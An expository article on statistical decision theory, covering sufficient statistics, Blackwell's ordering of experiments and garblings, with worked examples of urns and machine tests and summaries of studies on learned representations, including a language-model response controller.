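# How much information a decision-maker must keep: sufficient statistics, Blackwell's ordering of experiments and the tradeoff between value and information

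## Decisions, experiments and the claim that a good regulator must be a model

A regulator is a device, an organism or a person that acts on a system to hold some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that anyone who builds a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has thereby built a model of the system. They counted a regulator as successful if it made outcomes as predictable as the situation allowed, and as a model if each state of the system determined what the regulator did. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but said these are needlessly complex. They expected the result to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates for its owner's survival and would therefore have to form models of its surroundings.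 *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on consciousness, accepts the claim and counts even a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. But researchers have disputed the word "model" for years. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem shows less than its title claims. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes criticism of its loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", while Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, rebuilt it around a stricter sense of "model".

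Statistical decision theory, information theory and control theory let us study Conant and Ashby's question without settling what a model is. A decision-maker observes part of the world, keeps some of what it observed, and acts on what it kept. We can ask which facts it must keep to act as well as possible. The answer may depend on whether it faces one known decision or must be ready for any. Keeping fewer facts than it needs makes its decisions worse but saves memory or communication, so we would also like to know how much each extra bit improves performance.

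### Decision problems

A decision problem consists of a set of states, exactly one of which is the true one, a prior probability for each state, a set of actions, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. Tamuz (2026), in the lecture notes *The Value and Cost of Information*, describes an urn that can serve as an example. With probability 1/2 it holds six red balls and four green ones (the "red urn"), and otherwise four red and six green (the "green urn"). Someone guesses which urn it is and earns 1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The two urns are the states and the two guesses are the actions. Both sets are finite here, a restriction that van Rooyen (2025) defends in *On Experiments* on the ground that a digital computer has only finitely many states.

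Statisticians often minimize expected loss where economists maximize expected payoff. The two are equivalent, since a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed. Whether to include a prior matters more. The statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, left it out of his definition. He described each action by a list of losses, one per state, and judged a way of deciding by its list of expected losses. These lists don't always show which of two methods is better. Always guessing "red urn" is perfect when the urn is red and useless when it is green, so comparing it with another method requires deciding how much weight each state deserves. A prior supplies those weights and reduces each list to a single number.

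With a probability p for the red urn, guessing "red urn" has an expected payoff of p and guessing "green urn" one of 1 − p, so the best available is the larger of the two. In general the best expected payoff at given probabilities is

V(p) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

With two states, the sum for each action is a straight line in p. V is the highest of these lines at each p, so it is convex, meaning it bends only upwards. For the urn, V falls from 1 at p = 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/2, then rises back to 1 at p = 1.

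Regret is how much lower an action's payoff is than that of the best action available in the same state. A wrong guess about the urn has a regret of 1 and a right guess has none. A bad outcome can involve zero regret, as when a surgeon loses a patient whom nobody could have saved. Since the decision-maker's choice doesn't affect the best payoff available in each state, the action with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff.

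### Experiments, posteriors and value

An experiment is any source of observations, whether a medical test, a sensor or a message from a colleague. For the purposes of decision theory it is a table that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Drawing one ball from the urn is this experiment:

| | Red ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Green urn | 0.4 | 0.6 |

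Each row adds up to 1. The table contains neither the prior nor the payoffs, so people with different opinions and aims can perform the same experiment. Drawing a ball, putting it back and drawing again is a different experiment, with four possible observations. From the red urn, two reds come up with probability 0.36, each of the two mixed orders with probability 0.24, and two greens with probability 0.16. From the green urn, two reds come up with probability 0.16 and two greens with probability 0.36, while each mixed order still has probability 0.24.

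The posterior is the set of probabilities of the states after an observation. Bayes' rule gives it: multiply the prior of each state by the entry for that state in the column of the observation, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, for an observation x,

P(s | x) = P(s) P(x | s) / Σₜ P(t) P(x | t),

where t runs over all the states. A red ball takes the probability of the red urn from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and a green ball takes it to 0.4. Someone who had started at 0.9 would end, after a red ball, at 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The same experiment thus produces different posteriors for people with different priors. For each of them, however, the posteriors average out to the prior they began with: here 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. It could hardly be otherwise, since anyone who expected an experiment to raise the probability of the red urn on average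 would have reason to raise it before drawing.

The value of an experiment in a given decision problem is the highest expected payoff that a decision-maker can reach by acting on its observations. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, who apply the theory to groups of language models answering the same question, break the calculation into steps. For each observation, find the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior; weight that payoff by the probability of the observation; then add up over the observations. The formula is

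Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) u(a, s).

One draw from the urn has a value of 0.6, which a person gets by guessing the urn that matches the ball. Without a draw, the best possible value is 0.5. Some writers call the difference of 0.1 the value of information, so it helps to check whether an author means the value with the draw or the gain over having no draw.

The difference is never negative because V is convex, which means that its average over the posteriors is at least its value at the prior, their average. Before the draw, the guesser's p is 0.5 and V is 0.5. Afterwards, p is either 0.6 or 0.4, and V is 0.6 in both cases. Choosing at random after the observation does not help, because a mixture of actions has an expected payoff no higher than that of the best action in it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds that random choice still matters when one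 compares lists of payoffs state by state, without a prior.

### What a decision-maker keeps, and how to count it

A representation is what the decision-maker keeps of its observations. It may be a function of them, or it may involve chance, in which case a second table gives the probability of each representation after each observation. The state does not appear in this table, so any randomness has to come from a source unrelated to the state, such as a coin toss or noise on a wire.

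If a person draws twice from the urn and writes down only the number of red balls, she loses the order of the draws. The two mixed orders both lead to a posterior of 0.5, so her note gives her the same posterior as the full record would. A person who writes down only whether the two colours matched learns nothing about which urn he has, because a match has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 in either urn. His posterior therefore equals his prior.

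Information theory counts such losses in bits, starting from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a state S is

H(S) = −Σₛ P(s) log₂ P(s).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin none. Entropy is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no answers per toss needed to record a long run of tosses. Conant and Ashby considered the best regulator to be the one whose outcomes had the lowest entropy. This measure works even when outcomes can be classified but not measured, as with the species of fish in a trawl. But it ignores whether the outcomes are good, since a regulator that causes the same disaster every time has an outcome entropy of zero. A decision problem avoids this difficulty by giving each outcome a payoff.

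Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between a state S and an observation X it is

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X),

where the last term is the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the observations. For one draw from the urn the calculation is short. The prior has an entropy of 1 bit. Either colour of ball leaves posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, whose entropy is 0.971 bits, so one ball carries only 0.029 bits about the urn. QuantEcon obtains 0.0201 for the same table because the lecture uses natural logarithms, which measure the same quantity in larger units. Two draws carry 0.057 bits.

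The data-processing inequality is the rule that no treatment of an observation can add information about the state. If the representation T depends on the state only through the observation X, then

I(S; T) ≤ I(S; X).

The proof counts the information X and T together give about the state S in two ways. If we count X first, the total is I(S; X), because once X is known, anything else in T is noise unrelated to the state. If we count T first, the total is I(S; T) plus whatever X adds, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(S; T) cannot exceed I(S; X). In the urn example, the number of reds retains all of the 0.057 bits from two draws, while the note about matching colours retains none. QuantEcon points out that the successive layers of a neural network form the same kind of chain, so no layer can carry more information about the target than the one before it.

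The inequality also applies to actions. A decision-maker computes its action from its representation, so the mutual information between state and action cannot exceed the mutual information between state and representation. A representation with two possible values, for example, can carry at most one bit. Information theory applies to decisions because good performance requires actions to depend on the state to some degree, and that degree sets the minimum number of bits that must pass through memory or along a channel.

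### Decisions in sequence

Most regulators act repeatedly, and each action affects what they face next. This is usually described as a Markov decision process. At every step the process is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action and receives a payoff that depends on both, and the process moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A good policy has a high expected total payoff, with later payoffs usually discounted by a fixed factor for each step of delay. For a machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 on a day without maintenance and 0.01 on a day with it, "maintain it every second day" is a policy, and so is "run it until it breaks".

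Often the decision-maker cannot see the state and has only observations whose probabilities depend on it. Such a process is called "partially observable". A policy must then use the history of observations and actions, which gets longer at every step, so the decision-maker usually has to choose what to keep.

### A machine and two tests

Most of the theory can be worked through by hand using the example of a machine that may be faulty. The machine is faulty with probability 1/2, and an inspector can use either of two tests. The "balanced test" gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the machine is faulty or sound. The "one-sided test" comes up positive half the time when the machine is faulty and never when it is sound.

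| | Balanced test: positive | Balanced test: negative | One-sided test: positive | One-sided test: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of numbers come from QuantEcon, which presents them as matrices without the machine example. The balanced test is the urn experiment with 0.8 in place of 0.6. It misses a fifth of the faults and raises a false alarm on a fifth of the sound machines. The one-sided test misses half of the faults but never raises a false alarm. Which test an inspector should prefer depends on the decision.

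Two decision problems are enough here. In the "guessing" problem, the inspector says whether the machine is faulty, and the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the "costly repair" problem, the inspector chooses between repairing the machine and leaving it alone. Repair brings a small gain if the machine is faulty and a large loss if it is not.

| | Guess "faulty" | Guess "sound" | Repair | Leave |
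|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sound | 0 | 1 | −9 | 0 |

Either mistake in the guessing problem has a regret of 1. In the costly repair problem, leaving a faulty machine alone has a regret of 1 and repairing a sound one has a regret of 9.

Bayes' rule gives the posteriors. A positive result on the balanced test has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Faulty machines contribute 0.4 to this total, so a positive result raises the probability of a fault to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A negative result is equally likely and lowers the probability of a fault to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

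The one-sided test is positive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Only faulty machines produce a positive result, so it makes the probability of a fault 1 for any prior above zero. A negative result has probability 0.75, of which faulty machines account for 0.25. The probability of a fault after a negative result is therefore 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, compared with 0.2 for the balanced test.

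## What must be kept for a single decision problem

### Fisher's sufficient statistics

Statisticians asked how far they could shorten a set of data without losing relevant information decades before anyone framed the question in terms of payoffs. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, saw this shortening as the purpose of statistical methods. He called a statistic (any quantity computed from the sample) "sufficient" if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown quantity. According to the online notes *Sufficient Statistics*, he had apparently first noticed the property in 1920. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, traces it to a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had claimed that the best way to estimate the spread of a bell curve was to average the absolute deviations from the mean. Fisher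 showed that the average squared deviation contains all the sample's information about the spread, and that averaging absolute deviations takes about 14% more observations to do as well.

The simplest example is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. If someone flips it n times, every sequence with k heads has the same probability, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If there were two heads in three flips, for instance, the tail is equally likely to have come first, second or third, whatever the value of p. Once the number of heads is known, the order gives no further evidence about p, so the number of heads is sufficient.

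Fisher admitted that his definition was awkward to use, since checking a statistic meant comparing it with infinitely many others. The factorization criterion avoids this. A statistic T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the observations splits into two factors,

P(x | s) = g(s, T(x)) h(x),

so that the state s appears only alongside T(x). For the coin, g is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and h is 1. Jerzy Neyman proved a first version in 1935, and Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage a more general one in 1949, as the MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) recount.

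The criterion also links Fisher's definition to posteriors. When the two factors are put into Bayes' rule, h(x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The posterior then depends on the observations only through T(x), whatever the prior. Conversely, if T determines the posterior for just one prior that gives every state positive probability, we can rearrange Bayes' rule to get P(x | s) = [P(s | x) / P(s)] P(x). This has the required form, so T is sufficient and determines the posterior for every other prior too. Fisher would not have argued this way, because he considered priors on unknown quantities arbitrary.

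With only two states, the ratio of the two probabilities of an observation is always a sufficient statistic. Suppose that the inspector from the machine example runs the balanced test three times, with independent errors. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each negative result divides them by 4. The eight possible sequences of results therefore reduce to four counts:

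| Positive results | Probability if faulty | Probability if sound | Probability of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.015 |

The four posteriors differ, so the inspector cannot merge any of the counts and still have a sufficient statistic. Statisticians call the count "minimal sufficient", which means that anyone with another sufficient statistic can compute the count from it.

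Which statistic is sufficient depends on the assumed probability distribution. For measurements that follow a bell curve of known spread, the average is sufficient for the centre. Fisher contrasted this with a case where lines pass through a fixed point at random angles and the measurements are the points where they cross a given straight line. These crossings are also spread symmetrically around a centre, but extreme values are so common that the average of 100 crossings estimates the centre no better than a single crossing. Someone who keeps only the average is therefore relying on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

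### From sufficiency to decisions

Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that, under quite general conditions, a sufficient statistic is good enough for making decisions, and extended the result to experiments carried out in stages. This does not follow immediately from Fisher's definition of sufficiency, which concerns information.

The proof compares a person who has the full record of the coin flips and some rule for acting on it with a person who kept only the number of heads. The second person can invent a record by picking at random one of the orders with that number of heads, then apply the first person's rule to it. Given the number of heads, every order is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so invented records have the same probabilities as real ones. The second person therefore does as well on average as the first for every bias and every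 set of payoffs. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives the general form of this argument.

In *A Characterization of Sufficiency* (1955), Bahadur proved a converse for decision problems that meet certain structural conditions, as many estimation problems do. In these problems, rules based on a statistic can match all other rules only if the statistic is sufficient. Kudo, in *On Partial Prior Information and the Property of Parametric Sufficiency*, summarizes this line of work similarly, saying that a statistic is sufficient if and only if relying on it loses nothing in a certain statistical problem. A single problem of the right kind can thus require a decision-maker to keep everything relevant, but many problems require much less.

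### What one loss requires

The inspector with three test results can illustrate this. In the guessing problem, she should say "faulty" when the probability of a fault is above 1/2, so she only needs to know whether most of the results were positive. In the costly repair problem, repair has an expected payoff of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, where p is now the probability of a fault. This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so she needs to know whether all three results were positive. In each problem one yes-or-no note replaces the four counts, but the two problems need different notes:

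| What the inspector keeps | Value in the guessing problem | Value in the costly repair problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positives | 0.896 | 0.22 |
| Whether most were positive | 0.896 | 0 |
| Whether all were positive | 0.752 | 0.22 |

The majority note is useless for deciding whether to repair because it raises the probability of a fault only to 0.896, just below the 0.9 needed to justify a repair.

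Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, states the general rule for programs that predict a label from an input. Here the label is the state and the input is the observation. A representation is sufficient for a decision problem exactly when some optimal rule can be computed from it. If each observation has only one optimal action, the decision-maker may merge two observations exactly when they have the same optimal action. The proof is that a decision-maker who merges observations with different optimal actions must treat them alike, and so sometimes acts wrongly, while one who never merges such observations can assign the optimal action to each value of the representation. Merging all observations that have the same optimal action gives the coarsest sufficient representation, which Sevetlidis calls the "Bayes quotient".

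Suppose two inputs have probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 of the label "yes". Someone who loses 1 for each wrong label should say "yes" both times, so the inputs can share a representation. Someone who has to report the probability itself needs to know which input it was. If the two inputs are equally common and the representation merges them, the best report is 0.75, which increases the expected squared error by 0.04 and the expected log loss by about 0.17 bits. The distinction can also matter when there are only two actions. If "yes" means a faulty machine in the costly repair problem, the inspector should repair at 0.95 and leave the machine alone at 0.55.

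| Loss | Best action | What must be kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one | Name the most likely class | The most likely class |
| Squared error of a numerical prediction | Report the conditional mean | The conditional mean |
| Squared error of a reported probability, two classes (Brier loss) | Report the probability | The probability |
| Log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label | Report the probability of every label | The full distribution |

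The conditional mean is the average of the quantity given the observation. It is the best report under squared error because the expected loss of a report a is (a − mean)² plus the variance, and the variance does not depend on a. Similarly, expected log loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus a penalty that is zero only when the report matches that distribution.

Log loss is an example of the kind of problem Kudo had in mind. If the labels are the states, the best action is to report the posterior, so any representation sufficient for this one problem must determine the posterior. Such a representation is also a sufficient statistic in Fisher's sense, by the rearrangement of Bayes' rule above, provided the prior gives every state nonzero probability.

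### When several actions are equally good

Ties between actions make it easier to merge observations. If two actions are optimal after one observation and only one of those actions is optimal after a second observation, the decision-maker can merge the observations and take the action that is optimal after both. In general, a group of observations can share a representation if the same action is optimal after each of them.

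Checking this pair by pair is not enough. Li and Shen (2026) give a counterexample in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, in which a controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. This table gives the losses for a case where the controller could see the state directly, and the question is which states its representation may merge.

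| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assist | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Asking is optimal in states 1 and 2, assisting in states 1 and 3, and declining in states 2 and 3. Any two states can therefore share a representation, but all three cannot, because each action is wrong in one of them. A controller that chose each action with probability 1/3 would have an expected regret of 1/3 in every state, and no other mixture has a lower worst-case regret.

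The representation needs only two values here, such as one for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. Grouping any other pair of states would work equally well, so there is no unique coarsest representation, unlike in problems where each observation has a single best action.

With m actions, it is enough to check groups of up to m states. If no single action is optimal in every state of a larger group, we can pick, for each action, a state in the group where it is not optimal. These states number at most m, and no action is optimal in all of them. Li and Shen use Helly's theorem about overlapping convex sets to prove the same bound when the decision-maker may randomize and tolerates a small regret. A representation also never needs more than m values, because it can always name an optimal action.

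### What trained networks keep

A decision-maker may keep much more than its problem requires, and training a network to perform well does not directly reward discarding the excess. Sevetlidis tested this first on artificial data. A hidden sign determined which of two labels was more likely, and a hidden level from 1 to 5 set that label's probability, from 0.55 to 0.95. The sign alone was enough to choose the best label. But when predicting probabilities, the expected log loss was 0.562 nats with the sign alone and 0.504 with both the sign and the level.

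Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy inputs that reflected both variables. Some networks learned to name the more likely label and others to predict its probability. Each kind had a wide version and a version with a narrow "bottleneck" layer that limited what could pass through. After training, Sevetlidis froze each network and fitted "probes", small predictors that try to read a variable from the network's internal representation. Probes read the sign almost perfectly from every trained network. Averaged over 30 training runs, probes for the level were right 20% of the time on the narrow label-naming network, the same as random guessing, 31% on the wide label-naming network and 48% on the wide probability-predicting one.

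A second experiment used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families. Sevetlidis started from an image network that had already learned to classify everyday pictures, and trained versions of it to recognize the family, genus or species. Probes then tried to identify the species:

| Training target | Size of representation | Species identified correctly |
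|---|---|---|
| Family | 64 numbers | 31.5% |
| Family | 512 numbers | 42.9% |
| Species | 64 numbers | 51.5% |
| Species | 512 numbers | 54.2% |

The narrow family network identified families at least as well as the wide one, so the species information it dropped was of no use for its task. It still kept much more species information than the task required. The probe identified species more than twice as often as someone who knew the family perfectly and guessed among its species, who would be right only about 14% of the time. Much of this extra information may come from the network's earlier training, since probes on the original network already identified species 46% of the time. The probe accuracies are lower bounds, because a simple probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. None of the networks was optimal at its own task, so the results on these photographs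 illustrate the theorem but do not strictly test it.

### Missing information in a language-model controller

A controller can also keep too little information, but poor performance alone does not show that it has. It may do badly because its input lacks necessary facts, because it can only use simple rules, or because its training went wrong. Li and Shen separate these causes by computing four average losses: the lowest possible with full information, the lowest with the restricted input, the lowest with the restricted input and the allowed kind of rule, and the loss of the rule that training produced. Each is at least as large as the one before it, and the three differences between successive losses add up to the total excess loss.

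Their controllers received on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a language model's internal activity in terms of relatively few active features at a time. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a controller with 16 features produced these losses on 96 test situations, with another language model scoring the responses:

| | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice with full information | 0.338 | |
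| Best rule using the 16 features | 0.398 | 0.060 |
| Best linear rule using them | 0.444 | 0.047 |
| Linear rule obtained by training | 0.466 | 0.022 |

Li and Shen rounded each figure separately. Perfect training would have removed only 0.022 of the excess. Restricting the rule accounted for 0.047, which fell to 0.007 when the rule could use pairs of features. No change to the controller could remove the remaining 0.060, since that would require a different input.

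The study's main results concern another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The controller received only two features and the text of the policy governing the request. Li and Shen combined two people's ratings of the model's responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality into a loss between 0 and 1. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to select the features, the best possible rule using the controller's inputs had a loss 0.1166 higher than the best rule with full information when the features came from one autoencoder, and 0.1082 higher when they came from a second. The gaps were 0.0345 and 0.0353 on an earlier sample of 80 situations, but that sample included policy areas used to select the features.

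One pair of requests shows how such a gap arises. The first involved an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the second asked for fabricated supporting documents. Both had the same policy, and neither activated either feature, so the controller could not distinguish them. Assisting with the first and declining the second gives an average loss of 0.05, while the best single response to both, declining, gives 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after seeing the data, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

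Two on/off features have four combinations, and three well-chosen labels would have been enough to mark the best action in each of the 96 situations. These gaps therefore arose because the features distinguished the wrong situations, not because there were too few bits. Li and Shen ranked the features one at a time, so a better pair may exist. They did not determine whether the missing facts were absent from the language model itself or were lost in the autoencoder or the selection.

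The sample has other limits. All the situations were synthetic, and people rated only one response per action in each situation, 528 in total. The "best" action is the one with the lowest recorded loss, so noise in the ratings can change the gap even if the ratings are right on average. Automatic scores also produced positive gaps, but their correlation with the human scores was only 0.38. The conflict that pairwise checks miss appeared only in a constructed example. A candidate Li and Shen found among natural-language requests failed to replicate.

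### A table of actions

Someone facing one fixed decision problem can work out the best action for every possible observation, write the actions in a table and discard everything else. For three balanced tests and a costly repair, the table is "repair if all three are positive, otherwise leave". It contains neither the probability of a fault nor the error rates of the tests. Few people would call it a model of the machine, though Conant and Ashby's definition is broad enough to include a regulator whose actions depend on the state in this way. Calculating the table requires the probabilities, but the inspector can use it without them, and she might have found the same rule by trial and error.

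Such a table has a disadvantage when the problem changes. If the loss from repairing a sound machine falls from 9 to 3, repair is the better choice whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.75, so two positive results out of three are now enough. An inspector who recorded the number of positives can switch to the new rule immediately, but one who recorded only whether all three were positive cannot, because she can't tell two positives from none. Blackwell's theorem implies that she would need a sufficient statistic to be ready for any payoffs. If she had to make a sequence of decisions, she would also have to keep any information that might matter for later ones.

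## Blackwell's theorem: when one experiment is at least as good for every decision

An inspector who doesn't yet know what a repair will cost, or what she will have to decide, would like a test that is worth at least as much as the alternative whatever the actions, payoffs and prior turn out to be. Blackwell's theorem shows how to recognize such a test from the two tests' probability tables alone.

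Suppose a device runs the balanced test and then randomly flips the result a quarter of the time. A faulty machine now tests positive with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and a sound one with probability 0.35. This "65% test" is a garbling of the balanced test, meaning that it replaces each observation with a random one whose probabilities depend only on the original observation, not on the state. Anyone with the balanced test can reproduce the 65% test by tossing two coins and flipping the result when both land heads, so it can't be worth more than the balanced test in any decision problem. The converse is the surprising part of the theorem. If one experiment is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first.

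### Four equivalent conditions

Let A and B be two experiments on the same finite set of states, each with finitely many observations. Write A(x | s) and B(y | s) for the entries in their tables. The following conditions are equivalent:

1. In every decision problem, the value of A is at least the value of B.
2. B is a garbling of A. That is, there are probabilities M(y | x), the same in every state, such that B(y | s) = Σₓ A(x | s) M(y | x).
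3. Whatever the set of actions, a person with A can produce every table of action probabilities, state by state, that a person with B can produce.
4. For every convex function φ of the posterior, the average of φ is at least as high under A as under B, starting from a prior that gives every state positive probability.

When these conditions hold, A ranks above B in the Blackwell order. The fourth condition means that A's posteriors are more spread out than B's. The posteriors average to the prior under both experiments, so A's can give a higher average for every function that bends upwards only if they are more spread out. Economists call this a "mean-preserving spread".

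Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced the comparison in *Reconnaissance in Game Theory*, which RAND's list of H. F. Bohnenblust's publications dates to 1949. They considered one experiment more informative than another if every list of expected losses attainable with the second was also attainable with the first. In 1951 Blackwell showed that an experiment is more informative, in this sense, than any garbling of it. He proved the converse for two states but left it open for three or more. Sherman and Stein then proved it for finitely many observations. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many observations. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, acknowledge that the finite theorem is Sherman and Stein's but keep the usual name.

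### Why the conditions are equivalent

Suppose B is a garbling of A. A person with A can invent an observation from B by applying the garbling to her own observation, much as the person who kept only the number of heads invented a record of the flips. In every state, the invented observations have the same probabilities as B's real ones, so applying any rule designed for B to them produces the same actions with the same probabilities. The second condition therefore implies the first and third.

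van Rooyen gets back from the third condition to the second by a neat choice of actions. Let the available actions be to name one of B's observations. A person with B can produce B's own table by naming what he saw. If a person with A can produce that table too, her rule for choosing what to name is a garbling of A into B.

Getting from the first condition to the second is harder, because a person with A might need a different way of imitating B in each decision problem, while a garbling has to work for all of them at once. The proof assumes that no garbling of A yields B and constructs a decision problem in which B is worth more:

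1. Collect all the tables that someone could produce by garbling A into B's set of observations. Choosing at random between two garblings is also a garbling, so this collection is convex. It is also closed and bounded.
2. By assumption, B's table lies outside the collection. The separating hyperplane theorem allows us to place a flat boundary between a closed convex set and any point outside it. In this case, that means there are numbers w(y, s) for which Σ w(y, s) B(y | s), summed over all observations and states, is larger than the same sum for any table in the collection.
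3. Turn these numbers into payoffs. The actions are again to name one of B's observations, and naming y in state s pays u(y, s) = w(y, s) / P(s), where P is any prior that gives every state positive probability.
4. A person with B who names what he saw has an expected payoff of Σ w(y, s) B(y | s), since the prior cancels. A person with A can produce only tables in the collection, so she earns less even with her best rule. B is therefore worth more than A in this problem, which contradicts the first condition.

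The proof works with any such prior, so one prior is enough to establish the ranking for all of them. Bertschinger and Rauh explain this directly by noting that multiplying the payoffs in each state by the ratio of the new prior to the old one has the same effect as changing the prior.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) replaces the hyperplane with a zero-sum game in which one player picks losses for each of B's observations and the other picks a garbling of A. If the second player can match B against any given losses, her equilibrium strategy is a single garbling that matches B against all of them. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) gives another short proof, which extends to information that arrives over time or reaches several people.

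The condition on posteriors follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who sees only the garbled observation y doesn't know which x it came from, so her posterior is an average of the posteriors for each possible x, weighted by how likely each x is given y. For example, a positive result on the 65% test came from a positive on the original test with probability 0.75, which gives a posterior of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so every convex φ has a lower or equal average after garbling. In the other direction, the best expected payoff V of any decision problem is a convex function of the posterior, so the fourth condition includes the first as a special case.

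### Two tests with no ranking

The balanced and one-sided tests illustrate the theorem when neither experiment is a garbling of the other. In the guessing problem, the inspector with the balanced test follows the result and is right 80% of the time. With the one-sided test, she is always right after a positive result, which has probability 0.25. After a negative result, she guesses "sound" and is right two times in three, so her overall probability of being right is 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75.

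The costly repair problem reverses the order of the two tests. Repair is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 0.9. The balanced test never raises it above 0.8, so the inspector leaves every machine alone and earns nothing. A positive result on the one-sided test makes a fault certain, and repairing then earns 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

| | Posterior probabilities of a fault | Value in the guessing problem | Value in the costly repair problem |
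|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One-sided test | 1/3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 65% test | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

These two problems are examples of the separating payoffs in the proof, and neither depends on precisely chosen numbers. If repairing a sound machine costs L instead of 9, the balanced test is worth more for L between 0.25 and 1.5, and the one-sided test is worth more for any higher L.

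For two states and tests with two possible results, Blackwell found that one test stands above another exactly when the interval between its two posteriors contains the other's interval. The balanced test's interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the one-sided test's from 1/3 to 1. Neither contains the other, so the two tests have no ranking. Both contain the 65% test's interval, from 0.35 to 0.65, so both tests stand above it. The inspector can imitate the 65% test with the one-sided test by reporting "positive" after 95% of its positives and 35% of its negatives. Faulty machines then come up positive with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65, and sound ones with probability 0.35.

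With two states but more observations, it is enough to compare the averages of max(p − t, 0) for every threshold t between 0 and 1, where p is the posterior probability of one state. QuantEcon explains that this works because we can build any convex function of p from these functions plus a straight-line function, which has the same average under both experiments. Each threshold corresponds to a repair problem in which repair is the better choice when p is above t. The balanced test has the higher average at t = 0.5 (0.15 versus 0.125), the two tests tie at t = 0.6, and the one-sided test has the higher average at t = 0.9 (0.025 versus 0).

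### How to search for a garbling

In general, finding a garbling means finding numbers M(y | x) that are nonnegative, add up to 1 for each x, and reproduce B's table. These requirements are all linear, so linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can decide whether such numbers exist. Van Rooyen's program, which always has a solution, finds the M that brings the garbled table closest to B's, measured by the sum of absolute differences between entries, with each state weighted by its prior probability. If every state has positive prior probability, the minimum is zero exactly when B is a garbling of A.

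We can do this by hand for the two tests. To imitate the balanced test with the one-sided one, the inspector has to report "positive" after 20% of negatives, because sound machines always test negative and she must match the balanced test's false alarms. To match its 0.8 for faulty machines, she would also have to report "positive" after 140% of positives. She can't go above 100%, which gives 0.6, and the shortfall of 0.2 is the program's minimum. When she imitates the one-sided test with the balanced one, the minimum is 0.125. The balanced test can give either result for both kinds of machine, so no garbling of it can produce a result that proves a fault. When the minimum is above zero, the solution to the "dual" program, which solvers usually return as well, supplies payoffs for a decision problem in which B is worth more.

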